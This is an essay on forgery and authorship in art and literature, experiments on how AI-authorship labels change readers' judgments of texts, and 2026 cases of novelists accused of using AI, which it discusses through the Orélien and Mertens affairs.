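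Van Meegeren's career fits Goodman's explanation well, and Dutton finds the explanation apt. Many people now wonder how anyone took van Meegeren's later fakes for Vermeers. Dutton thinks that *Emmaus* was at least a plausible Vermeer, although its faces had heavy-lidded, sunken eyes that Vermeer never painted. Once experts had accepted it, they counted such eyes as a feature of Vermeer's work. Each new fake could then look a little more like a van Meegeren, because the experts were comparing it with earlier van Meegerens.

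An undetected forgery can mislead people about much more than one picture. A student who learned about Vermeer in 1940 by looking at *Emmaus* was learning partly about van Meegeren. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that relying on experts is appropriate and necessary for understanding art, and that undetected forgeries may do much more harm than philosophers had recognised.

Goodman shows that viewers have a reason to want to know which picture is the original and which is the copy, even if they can't yet see why it matters. He doesn't show that originals are better, and he accepts that a copy by Rembrandt might improve on a lesser painter's original.

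Dutton disagrees with Lessing more fundamentally, because he thinks that people who look at a work of art are looking at something somebody *did*. In his main example, Smith listens to a recording of extremely difficult piano studies by Liszt and marvels at the pianist's speed. Jones then tells him that the pianist played them at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same.

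On Koestler's view, Smith is a snob or confused. Dutton thinks Smith's reaction is legitimate, because Smith thought he was hearing what ten fingers could do. According to Dutton, every work of art results from a performance, in which somebody solves problems and works within limits, and nobody can understand the work without some idea of those problems and limits. For example, 15th-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak. A viewer who merely finds the colours pleasant misses how each painter dealt with an awkward combination. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe completely.

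On this account, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, and naming the wrong artist is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A pianist who says he is improvising but plays a piece he has prepared misleads his audience about what he is doing, even if he wrote every note. If some stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, readers might not have to change their opinion of them much, because writing them would have been a similar achievement for either poet.

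Dutton does not think that fakes are worthless. Van Meegeren imitated 17th-century painting effectively in the 20th century, which few people could do, and the engineer who sped up the Liszt recording may deserve admiration too. Dutton only insists that people know which achievement they are admiring. On this view, the critics van Meegeren fooled could admit that they had mistaken one achievement for another without having to rank him alongside Vermeer.

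Dutton overreaches when he concludes that an exposed forgery is, as a work of art, "no longer the same object". His own distinction between enjoying and admiring suggests a milder conclusion. People can enjoy the shape of driftwood, but they can't admire its economy or wit, since nobody made it. Smith can likewise still enjoy the sound of the recording after he stops admiring the pianist. Hyde reports that the prevailing view among philosophers is a similar compromise, that forgeries can have aesthetic value but lack artistic value. On that view, Lessing is right about how *Emmaus* looks, and Dutton is right about how much it is worth as art. Dutton also says his claim is about the concept of art, not psychology, so experiments on how people react to labels couldn't settle it alone.

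### Can anyone forge a text?

Goodman cares which *Lucretia* is which because two paintings that look identical may still differ in some brushstroke that a viewer could learn to notice. That reason doesn't apply to two texts that match letter for letter, because there is no difference for a reader to find.

He therefore distinguished two kinds of art. A painting is "autographic", meaning that even the most exact duplicate isn't the genuine work. A poem or a novel is "allographic", meaning that any correctly spelled copy is genuine. A schoolchild who correctly copies out Thomas Gray's *Elegy* has produced the *Elegy*, just as the printer of the first edition did. She can't forge it, because her copy will either be the poem or contain mistakes.

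Goodman did not deny that people can use a text to deceive. Someone can forge a manuscript in Gray's handwriting, or write a new symphony and pass it off as Haydn's. Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* was a deception like the false Haydn, because it was a new picture passed off as a Vermeer and not a copy of an existing one. An article published under the name of someone who didn't write it is the same kind of deception, so Goodman's claim about spelling doesn't justify false bylines.

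Taken literally, the spelling test is also too strict. *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* points out that a copy of *Jane Eyre* with one misprint is still *Jane Eyre*, and that most people think they have read a novel if they have read a competent translation. A more serious objection, and the idea behind a famous short story, is that two texts with identical spelling may still be different works.

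In Jorge Luis Borges's "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939), a French writer of the early 20th century sets out to write, without copying, several pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. After thousands of discarded drafts he completes two chapters and part of another, and the absurdly admiring narrator finds them richer than the original. When Miguel de Cervantes calls history the mother of truth, the narrator reads it as conventional praise. When Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, writes the same words, the narrator finds in them a startling theory that truth is whatever people decide has happened. Menard's style is also archaic and a little affected, whereas Cervantes wrote in the ordinary Spanish of his day.

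Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the story. Goodman and Catherine Elgin held that there is only one work, that Cervantes wrote it, and that Menard only suggested a new way to read it. They accepted that a text would still be a text if monkeys at typewriters had produced it first, even though the monkeys couldn't understand any interpretation of it. David Lewis thought that a fiction is a story told by a particular person on a particular occasion, so Menard and Cervantes produced two different fictions in the same words.

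The critic Hugh Kenner doubted that anyone could do what Menard attempted. Menard would have to compare his drafts with Cervantes's text to know which to throw away, and correcting them to match would be copying. Kenner thought that if people can't imagine what somebody went through to produce a text, it is doubtful whether it is a work of art. This is close to Dutton's view, but it makes the artist's effort part of what a work is, not just part of how to appreciate it.

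The story does show that some of a text's features aren't in its words. Readers can't tell whether a style is archaic without knowing when it was written. But much of the difference between Borges's two texts comes from the three centuries separating their authors. Two articles on the same bus fares, written from the same accounts in the same week, would have no such gap, and "The fare rises to £2.40 in January" would mean the same in both.

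Peter Lamarque defends a version of Goodman's position with a story. Two poets, White and Black, independently write the same poem, and one publisher prints 500 copies for both of their books before deciding which sheets go into which book. A cleaner finds a spare sheet in the bin, takes it home and frames it. Lamarque thinks whoever reads the sheet can decide whose poem it is, because the sheet's history doesn't settle that.

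*Literary Indiscernibles* replies that the sheet might be neither poet's. Reading it as one poet's work can't make it so, because nobody can turn a copy of *Don Quixote* into *The Left Hand of Darkness* by deciding to read it that way. The paper also imagines a writer who happens to write the same words as Paul Auster's *The New York Trilogy*, prints them with a copy of the 1987 cover and gives the book to a friend as Auster's. The friend could reasonably complain that it wasn't Auster's book. That seems right, but the paper accepts that the friend would learn the same things about Auster's novel from either copy, so the complaint is about being deceived rather than about the novel.

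### What the author meant

Whether two identical texts can mean different things depends partly on how much an author's intention affects meaning. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a poem. They reasoned that if the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what she was trying to do, and if she failed, explaining her plan won't put it into the poem.

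Wimsatt and Beardsley discuss a line about singing mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", which resembles a line by John Donne. A critic could write to Eliot and ask whether he had Donne in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought his reply would tell the critic something about Eliot but settle nothing about the poem, which belongs to the public because it is made of public words. They later called the intentional fallacy a special case of the genetic fallacy. On their view, readers could judge a poem with no human author in the same way as any other.

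Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He begins with a sentence about women from an Honoré de Balzac story and asks who is speaking. It could be the hero, Balzac himself or the received wisdom of the time, and Barthes says nobody will ever know. He describes a text as a tissue of quotations from countless parts of a culture, which come together only in the reader. He argues that naming an author stops interpretation, because critics think they have explained the text once they have found the person behind it.

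If Barthes is right, readers of a text with no human author lack nothing that readers of other texts have. However, he was attacking the author's authority over what a text means. A reader of Balzac loses little by not knowing whose opinion of women a sentence expresses, but someone reading that a witness saw the mayor take a bribe needs to know who the witness was.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended the opposite position in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine somebody walking along a beach who finds squiggles in the sand that spell out a stanza by William Wordsworth. The walker assumes that a person wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the next stanza below the first. The walker might now decide that the sea is alive or that Wordsworth's ghost is haunting it, in which case the marks have an author after all. Otherwise, the waves made them by accident. Knapp and Michaels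 argue that accidental marks would only resemble words, so they wouldn't be a poem.

Scientists then emerge from a submarine offshore, delighted that their experiment has worked. The marks become language again although the sand has not changed, much as *Emmaus* stopped being a Vermeer without any change to the canvas. *What if?*, a response to Michaels, notes that almost everything he has published since 1982 contains some version of the claim that critics always deal with an author's intention.

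Knapp and Michaels themselves apply the example to computers. They say that whether a computer can speak depends on whether it can have intentions, which the wave poem doesn't help anyone decide. By their argument, machine text is language in the full sense if machines have intentions. Otherwise it is like the marks on the beach, unless the intentions of the people who build and use the machines are enough to make it language.

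Some lawyers take nearly the opposite view of speech by machines. According to *Against Theory, now with bots!*, Collins and Skover argue that the US Constitution should protect it because the people who receive it find it meaningful and useful. The essay treats intentionless speech as a fallacy and argues that the debate has progressed little since 1982. But people can benefit from marks that nobody meant, such as a valid proof that they can check for themselves.

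But if the waves spelled out next year's bus fares, the walker would have no reason to believe the figures, because the marks waves leave, unlike a good thermometer's reading, don't depend on the facts they seem to show. So the wave poem is a poor model for a text that somebody produced from a council's accounts.

Literary scholars who write about language models have also disagreed about how much intention explains. "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper, grounds meaning in communicative intent and holds that language models have no access to meaning. The critic Underwood (2021) agreed that research on language models was heading in a dangerous direction, but he thought the paper's premise made it harder to understand the models' social role. He held that people need to understand how models produce meaning to understand the risks. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing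 Words without Things*, argues that the meaning a model calculates can look like human meaning but has a fundamentally different place in the world. These views are compatible. For example, a widow may find a condolence letter perfectly intelligible and still mind that nobody felt the sympathy it expresses.

### From works of art to articles

Dutton's argument depends on what counts as an achievement in each kind of work. For a piano recording, that includes playing the notes with ten fingers. For an article about bus fares, it mostly means finding out why the council raised them and explaining it correctly. Readers who see a reporter's name assume that she did this work. If she never opened the accounts, her byline misrepresents an achievement, much as the speeded-up recording did. If she spent two days on them and somebody or something else wrote the sentences, the misrepresentation is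 smaller, because few people admire her for the sentences.

Dutton's improviser has counterparts in journalism too. A correspondent might write every word of a report "from the front line" herself, but do it in a hotel, using press releases. She would mislead readers about what she did, and checking who wrote the report wouldn't reveal that.

Most people read about bus fares to find out what a ticket will cost, though, not to admire the writer. Dutton quotes the philosopher Kendall Walton, who says that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God because it would be "too easy to be impressive". A correct list of fares may be less impressive if it was easy to write, but it's just as useful. The achievement argument is much stronger for a columnist people read for her style, an account of crossing a desert on foot, or an investigation that might win a prize.

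Even there, the argument supports an accurate label more than a ban. Dutton does not object to the engineers' recording if listeners know it is a collaboration between pianist and engineer, and the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam displays one of van Meegeren's religious pictures. Dutton also expects assumptions to change. If speeding up recordings became normal, listeners would credit the engineers with the speed instead of the pianist. Readers have already made a similar adjustment for politicians' speeches. If they stopped assuming that the person named above an article had chosen its words, the name would no longer mislead them about who did.

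Literary theory gives only limited support to readers who want to ignore where an informative article came from. Wimsatt and Beardsley limited their argument for disregarding the author's intention to literature, where Dutton thinks the author's achievement matters most. They contrasted poems with practical messages, which are "successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". Readers may find less to admire in an article about buses than in a poem, but they may have more reason to ask what its author intended.

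For instance, an article might report that the council will cut evening buses and ferries in winter, which leaves it unclear whether the evening buses will run in summer. That ambiguity might be a virtue in a poem, but a passenger needs to know, and the reporter can say what she meant. Whether she vouches for the claim is a separate question, and it is the one LessWrong's moderators care about. If nobody meant anything by the sentence, the passenger has to look up the council's decision or hope that whoever published the article has read the decision.

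## Experiments that change only the author label

Dutton's listener, Smith, lost his enthusiasm for a piano recording when he learned that engineers had sped it up. Researchers now do something similar to readers by telling them that a machine wrote the text they are reading. These experiments can measure how much people's opinion of a text depends on its words and how much on its stated author, but they can't settle whether Smith was right to react as he did.

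### Two designs

In a blind comparison, people judge human and machine texts without knowing which is which. If they prefer the machine's texts, something about the texts must explain the preference, but they might have chosen differently if they had known which texts the machine wrote.

In a label experiment, everyone reads the same text, but researchers tell some readers, chosen at random, that a person wrote it and others that a machine did. Any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the label. The experiment works whether the text is good or bad, so the result doesn't show how well machines write.

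Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University combined the two designs in a 2026 study. Each participant read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with an author label that was sometimes false, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio reports that the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human-written ones. But readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written.

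The finding about labels is more reliable than the one about quality. There were only three stories of each kind, so better human stories might have reversed the finding about quality. They would be less likely to change the effect of the label, because both kinds of story appeared under both labels.

### What blind readers prefer

Expert judges in the contest that Chakrabarty and Dhillon described mostly preferred human passages until the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares 28 such experts with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups judged short passages by trained writers and by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

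When the models had only instructions and examples, general readers chose the machine's passage as better written in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The researchers gave the extra training only to ChatGPT. After that training, general readers had an estimated 70% chance of choosing the machine's passage as better written, and experts had a 58% chance. The estimated chance of choosing it as the better match for the author's style was 80% for general readers and 74% for experts.

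General readers hardly agreed with one another, though. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on writing quality before the extra training and 0.12 after it, while experts scored 0.41 and 0.67. General readers' average preference for AI writing is therefore a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

The experts' change of mind supports the content view, because they had objected to something in the text that could be fixed. Before the model's extra training, they tended to reject the passages that a detector rated as most machine-like, partly because of their clichés. After training removed most of these habits, the experts largely stopped objecting.

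Porter and Machery's earlier study of poetry (2024) had already attracted wide attention. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that readers in the study identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Later work has extended the finding to prose, and to expert readers when the model has had extra training. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) found a modest preference for two ChatGPT-4o stories over the novelist Alberto Moravia's, but the study used only 20 readers and one Moravia story.

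When readers compare human and AI writing, the choice of human texts can decide the result. In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz in which readers chose between passages by people and by AI. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude had picked the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that short passages don't have to stay coherent for long, and says longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

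Researchers have studied informative articles less than fiction. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) compares data-based stories by an AI system with published stories by humans. Of 53 reviewers, 39 preferred the system's version, 13 preferred the human version and one called it a tie. The system's lead was largest on transparency, which the paper attributes to the system showing where each sentence came from. Human journalists could do that too, so the result partly reflects a useful feature that the human articles lacked. The system only tied with *The Pudding*, whose designers spend weeks on each article.

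Machine text may also be easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that a person had written the text they found more readable. Readers therefore still guess who wrote a text when the labels are removed, and some credit people with the machine's clear prose.

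In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), ten readers working in several languages preferred the human-written text to the machine-written one in about half of cases. They preferred it more often when they could tell which text a person had written. They may have favoured it because a person wrote it, or the machine texts that were easy to recognise may have been worse. Showing readers the same text under different author labels can separate these explanations, which a blind comparison can't do.

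### The disclosure penalty

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the largest set of label experiments, published in 2026 as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. The 16 experiments took place between March 2023 and June 2024 and had 27,491 participants in total. Most used poems or stories generated by ChatGPT. Some participants read that an AI had written the text, while others read that it was by "a poet" or "a participant in a prior study". Learning that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*.

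The penalty remained when the researchers attributed human-written stories to an AI, so it doesn't depend on readers noticing real faults in ChatGPT's stories. They gave each of 1,572 people one of five winning stories from the *Writer's Digest* competition, written between 2018 and 2022.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no statistically significant differences in readers' ratings when they changed the author label on a story. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and gave each of 254 people one of them, with the name of a fictional American writer, the name Claude or no author line. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line.

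But 4.52 is about 4% below 4.72, not far from the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their study was large enough to detect a medium effect but not one this small. Their result is compatible with a small penalty, no penalty or a slight benefit from naming an author of either kind. It is evidence against a large penalty, at least for short, cheerful stories.

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one anecdote, about an argument between passengers on a bus, in 99 different styles. For *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin took 30 of these retellings from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage in each pair better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

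| Labels the judges saw | People choosing GPT-4's passage | AI models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Changing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they saw no labels, and correct labels removed that preference. If a magazine prints good machine-written stories and labels them, readers' dislike of the label could similarly cancel out what they like about the prose.

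One weakness is that the human label named Queneau, who invented the exercises, so readers might reasonably suppose that he knew best how to do them. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on the AI models.

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story, so ratings may exaggerate how much they care who wrote it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the first part of a story and told only some of them that AI had written it. The label lowered their ratings. But *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* reports that the label didn't affect how much money or work people would give to read the ending, or their reading time. People may think less of a story because AI wrote it and still want to read the rest.

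Readers appear to have kept penalizing the AI label even as ChatGPT's stories became more engaging. In 2024, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu and Liu found that people disliked the AI label whoever had written the story, and that ChatGPT's stories were less engaging than human ones. Two years later, Sears and Weisberg again found that readers preferred the human label, although ChatGPT's stories were more engaging. The two studies used different stories, so they don't precisely measure ChatGPT's progress.

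### News and other informative writing

Someone reading a story for pleasure can mostly judge it by reading it, but a news reader usually can't check the facts, so a label could tell them more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a probability sample of UK adults, chosen to represent the population better than the volunteers in most earlier studies. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

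In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested how detailed a notice about AI use should be. They had ChatGPT-4o rewrite six political and lifestyle articles from mainstream outlets, changing some lightly and others heavily. Forty people read the articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice listed what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

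Only the detailed notice lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe. Both notices led people to check the articles' sources more often, especially the detailed one. Even so, about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed notices. The study is small, and its notices differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what put readers off. Under the European rule, an editor's review can remove the need for a label, but a label that mentioned such a review didn't reassure these readers.

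Readers who saw the one-line notice checked more but did not trust the article less. This is encouraging, since a careful person should do roughly that with an article that might contain a machine's mistakes. Prajod and colleagues treated checking as a sign of distrust, but participants said in interviews that they checked mainly because the topic interested them.

In earlier experiments with headlines, participants seem to have responded less carefully. Prajod and colleagues describe one in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers thought participants had taken the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

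### What changes the penalty

Raj and colleagues spent most of their experiments looking for something that would shrink the penalty. The first version of the work, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), found a penalty for emotional first-person poems but none for short stories. The later experiments found one for stories too. The researchers varied whether the characters were human, asked people to judge artistry or objective quality, and told them about AI's abilities (*Online Appendix*). Some of these changes seemed to matter once, but the effects didn't replicate. For instance, the penalty was smaller for a story about aliens in one experiment but not in the next.

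The kind of writing matters more when the comparison includes nonfiction. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) gave 261 Japanese readers texts of six kinds, all generated by GPT-4o. Readers rated the supposed author, were told that AI had produced or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, and rated the author again. The higher the stated share, the further the ratings fell. They fell most for personal letters, whose supposed writers lost about two points more on a trust scale from −18 to 18 than writers of encyclopedia entries, news reports and tutorials.

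Readers also explained why they had changed their ratings, and their reasons depended on what they had read:

| Reason for a lower opinion | Encyclopedia entries, news and tutorials | Personal letters |
|---|---|---|
| The author seemed less credible or expert | 39 | 7 |
| The text lost its sincerity or human touch | 7 | 22 |
| AI was inappropriate for this purpose | 4 | 29 |
| The author had made too little effort | 11 | 10 |

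These worries are sensible. Someone reading about an earthquake needs to know whether the facts are right, while a hospital patient wants to know whether a friend meant their kind words. A general dislike of machines would probably produce the same complaint about everything. But people can give a sensible reason for a reaction that has another cause, and these readers knew by the second rating that the researchers were interested in AI.

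Effort came up about equally often for both kinds of text. Todasco and Cesare asked their readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical answer was 148 minutes for the fictional American, 75 minutes when no author appeared and six minutes for Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew that Claude was the author. They may have valued the effort, or they may have enjoyed the story and concluded that it had taken longer. Todasco and Cesare suggest that future studies vary the apparent effort directly.

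On the researchers' measure of appeal, ratings of the prize-winning stories fell almost as much when the label credited a person using an AI (0.390) as when it credited an AI alone (0.393). Nakano and colleagues found more tolerance for partial AI use. Of 183 comments that called the use of AI appropriate or merely assistive, 125 were about texts with a stated AI share below half.

The wording of the labels may explain the difference. "Written using an AI model" could mean anything from checking the spelling to generating the whole article from one prompt, and readers may assume the AI wrote everything. Nakano and colleagues gave a percentage and highlighted the sentences the AI wrote. If so, a scale like Brewster's would be better than a bare statement that a writer used AI, although the detailed news notices show that more information can also lower trust.

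Todasco and Cesare found that when the story carried Claude's name, readers who felt positive about AI were much more willing to recommend it than other readers were. Readers' attitudes toward AI made less difference when the story carried a human name. The average penalty for an AI label can therefore be near zero even when one group of readers dislikes the label and another doesn't mind it.

It is harder to say whether readers mark machines down or mark people up. Haverals and Martin call their result a halo around human authorship, but every labelled pair had a human name on one passage and a machine's on the other, so either label could have affected readers' choices. Separating the two effects requires an unlabelled version for comparison. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the unlabelled stories scored lowest, which hints that readers rewarded the human name instead of punishing Claude's.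 But the difference could easily be chance, and readers can still imagine an author when none is named. Nakano and colleagues also saw some marking up, as several readers who learned that a text was 0% AI said they now thought more highly of its author. The researchers compare this to what people will pay for goods marked "handmade".

### Bias or information?

Different judgments of the same words under different labels don't by themselves show that readers are biased. The readers didn't know that the words were identical, and many of the labels were false. They may have responded reasonably to the label, like a customer with a nut allergy who refuses a nut-free cake because the shopkeeper has labelled it "contains nuts".

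The label naming Claude also gave readers accurate information about effort. Readers who thought Claude had spent six minutes on a story were much closer to the truth than those who thought a person had spent two and a half hours, because the American author was invented. This doesn't settle whether effort should affect how much readers enjoy a story, though Dutton would say it should at least affect how much they admire it.

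Raj and colleagues' more general explanation is that people find a text less authentic when AI was involved. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of their paper, gives a pooled penalty of 0.327, of which 0.292, or 89%, disappears once the analysis accounts for perceived authenticity. Readers may be responding reasonably to missing sincerity, or they may call a story inauthentic simply because it is labeled "AI". In the second case, the authenticity rating would mostly repeat the label, and accounting for it would remove the penalty whatever its cause.

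The case for bias is stronger when judges can see everything they need in the text. Haverals and Martin asked evaluators which of two passages better matched a style, such as Cockney, and the evaluators could read both in full. They also found that evaluators praised a feature under one name and criticised it under the other. A label can be evidence about facts that readers can't see, but it is hard to see how it could turn the same visible feature from a strength into a weakness.

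An experiment would need to use texts whose faults the researchers already know to separate bias from information. Suppose that fact-checkers find serious errors in 10% of a newspaper's human-written articles and 20% of its machine-written ones. Readers who expect errors in 12% and 22% are using the label well. Readers who expect errors in 12% and 40% overestimate the difference, because they expect a gap of 28 percentage points when the real gap is 10. Without the fact-checkers' figures, researchers would know only that both groups trust the machine-written articles less.

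Researchers could then remove the need to guess an article's accuracy from its label, for example by telling all readers that an independent checker had confirmed every claim. If the AI label still made the article seem less accurate, readers would be relying on the label over better evidence. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried a more limited version of this. Readers trusted news articles less when they had an AI label, although they still judged them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced the loss of trust, so at least part of it was probably a response to missing information.

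Effort and sincerity need their own tests. To test effort, researchers could tell some readers that a person wrote a story in six minutes, and others that someone spent two and a half hours rewriting it with an AI. To test sincerity, they could give readers of a condolence letter the sender's rough notes, which would show that the sender had the feelings before the AI worded them. If readers then minded the AI much less, they would mainly have been worried about effort or sincerity.

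Some readers would probably still prefer the person's work after learning all this. That needn't be a mistake, since people can value human authorship for its own sake, as Nick Laing does on the EA Forum. The preference becomes bias when it affects their answer to another question, such as whether the bus fares are correct. Researchers would therefore have to ask separately about accuracy, prose, effort and the wish to read more by the same author, because an overall score for "quality" mixes them together.

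### What a blind preference can't settle

Blind comparisons are some of the best evidence for judging an article by its content. They show that people can enjoy machine prose, and that a reader who calls all of it lifeless may be reacting to the label. But because they hide who or what wrote the text, they can't show whether readers have good reason to want to know. Shoppers who can't taste the difference between eggs from caged and free-range hens may still care which they are buying.

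Blind readers may also prefer a text because they were misled by it. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports that when people compared an argument by a person with one by an AI, about 54% thought the human one was better and 25% the AI one. Those who preferred the human text had dismissed sound reasoning in the AI's text as illogical. Those who thought the AI's text was at least as good had mistaken fabricated evidence for real research. Neither group's preference reliably showed which argument was better, and the second group would have benefited from a reason to check the evidence.

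*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI assistance can also give readers a mistaken impression of the writer and the writer's opinions. If that happened with an article like Druckenmiller's, a reader who wasn't shown the author label could enjoy the article more but come away with a poorer understanding of him.

Label experiments show that many readers care who wrote a text, but readers can care for bad reasons, and a majority's dislike of machine prose doesn't justify a ban. The experiments also show that disclosing AI use lowers readers' opinion of a text, which helps to explain why academic authors are reluctant to disclose it. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, says it is an open question whether this penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

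Anonymous review can keep the author label from affecting how referees judge the argument and the prose. Hiding the label matters even more if the editor also consults an AI model, since labels shifted the models' choices two and a half times as much as people's.

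## Novels accused of being machine-written

In the autumn of 2026, two novelists lost publishing deals after a detector suggested that AI had written some or all of their books. Both deny it. Critics had already praised one of the novels, so its case is a good test of the content view.

### The novel that left the Goncourt list

Thélyson Orélien is a Haitian-Canadian poet whose first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), follows a man who leaves Haiti and crosses a dozen countries in search of safety. French critics raved about it. On 2 September the Académie Goncourt put it on a list of 16 novels for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize (Murua, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*, 2026). It won the Fnac Novel Prize on 21 September and has won two other awards (Repeating Islands, *Thélyson Orélien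 Wins the 2026 FNAC Novel Prize*, 2026).

That same day, an anonymous account on X announced that Pangram had rated passages from the novel as almost entirely machine-written. *The Author Who Never Used AI* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the man behind the account soon identified himself as Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist for *Le Figaro*. He said that authors have a long-standing moral agreement with their readers, and he feared that books by machines would destroy it. Other detectors gave contradictory results, and both of Orélien's publishers stood by him, according to 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026). On 25 September the Académie withdrew the novel from its list. *The Guardian*, quoted in Repeating Islands' *On Thélyson Orélien* (2026), reported that the Académie wanted to "preserve the integrity of the Goncourt prize".

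Journalists re-tested Orélien's prose and found old plagiarism (Bock, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*). In an October letter, he admitted past plagiarism but denied using AI for the novel (The News International, 2026, *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing*). By 17 October he had given up trying to document the novel's origins, an effort his Quebec publisher, Boréal, had supported (Glorieux, 2026, *Allégations d'IA*).

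Four days later Boréal dropped him. It said new evidence showed that AI had played a part in the writing, despite his repeated assurances to the contrary, and that it would not reprint the book (La Télé, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026). Fabris's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (2026) reports that the evidence was traces in the metadata of the novel's files. The next day RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported that Orélien still maintained he had written the book himself. The German publisher Rowohlt has since cancelled its edition over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

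### Eleven drafts and one scan

In November, the literary agent Sara O'Keefe was selling *Wild Horse Country*, a romance by a new author, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. She had reportedly made a two-book sale in Germany and received offers from Holland and Italy (Entangled Text, *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag*, 2026). Then a British publisher told her that Pangram had found signs of AI generation in the novel.

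O'Keefe described her checks on the novel in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. Before signing Mertens, O'Keefe had asked her whether she had used AI, and Mertens had said no. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through two other detectors, Grammarly's and Winston's, and both had classified them as human-written. After the warning, Mertens showed her 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. Mertens said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but had not used an LLM for her prose.

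O'Keefe wrote that there was now "a significant question-mark" over the novel and that she was acting out of caution, but she didn't conclude that Mertens was lying. She stopped representing Mertens, suspended every deal under discussion and said she would unwind those already agreed. Mertens has since repeated in a public statement that she wrote the book herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

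### What the allegation changed

The accusation did not change the sentences in Orélien's novel. A critic who had found a chapter gripping learned nothing about the chapter from Pangram's score. If that critic now found it lifeless, the accusation would be a more likely reason than the prose.

In *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art*, the writer Lincoln Michel (2026) argues that it is normal and rational to change one's mind about a book after learning that AI wrote it, because people judge almost everything partly by how it was made. They think less of a memoir if its author invented the events, or of a novel if its author copied much of it. A photorealistic painting stops being impressive if it turns out to be a photograph. Some people reply that readers who liked a book before they learned this can't go back on their opinion. Michel compares this to calling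 someone a hypocrite for enjoying a supposedly non-fat yoghurt and then objecting that it wasn't non-fat.

The yoghurt is a good example because it separates two judgements. It still tastes as good as it did, but it isn't what the customer wanted to buy. Likewise, a critic can still find a chapter gripping but no longer admire the author for it, much as Dutton's listener could enjoy the speeded-up piano. Michel shows that the critic can reasonably stop admiring the author, but not that the critic should stop finding the chapter gripping.

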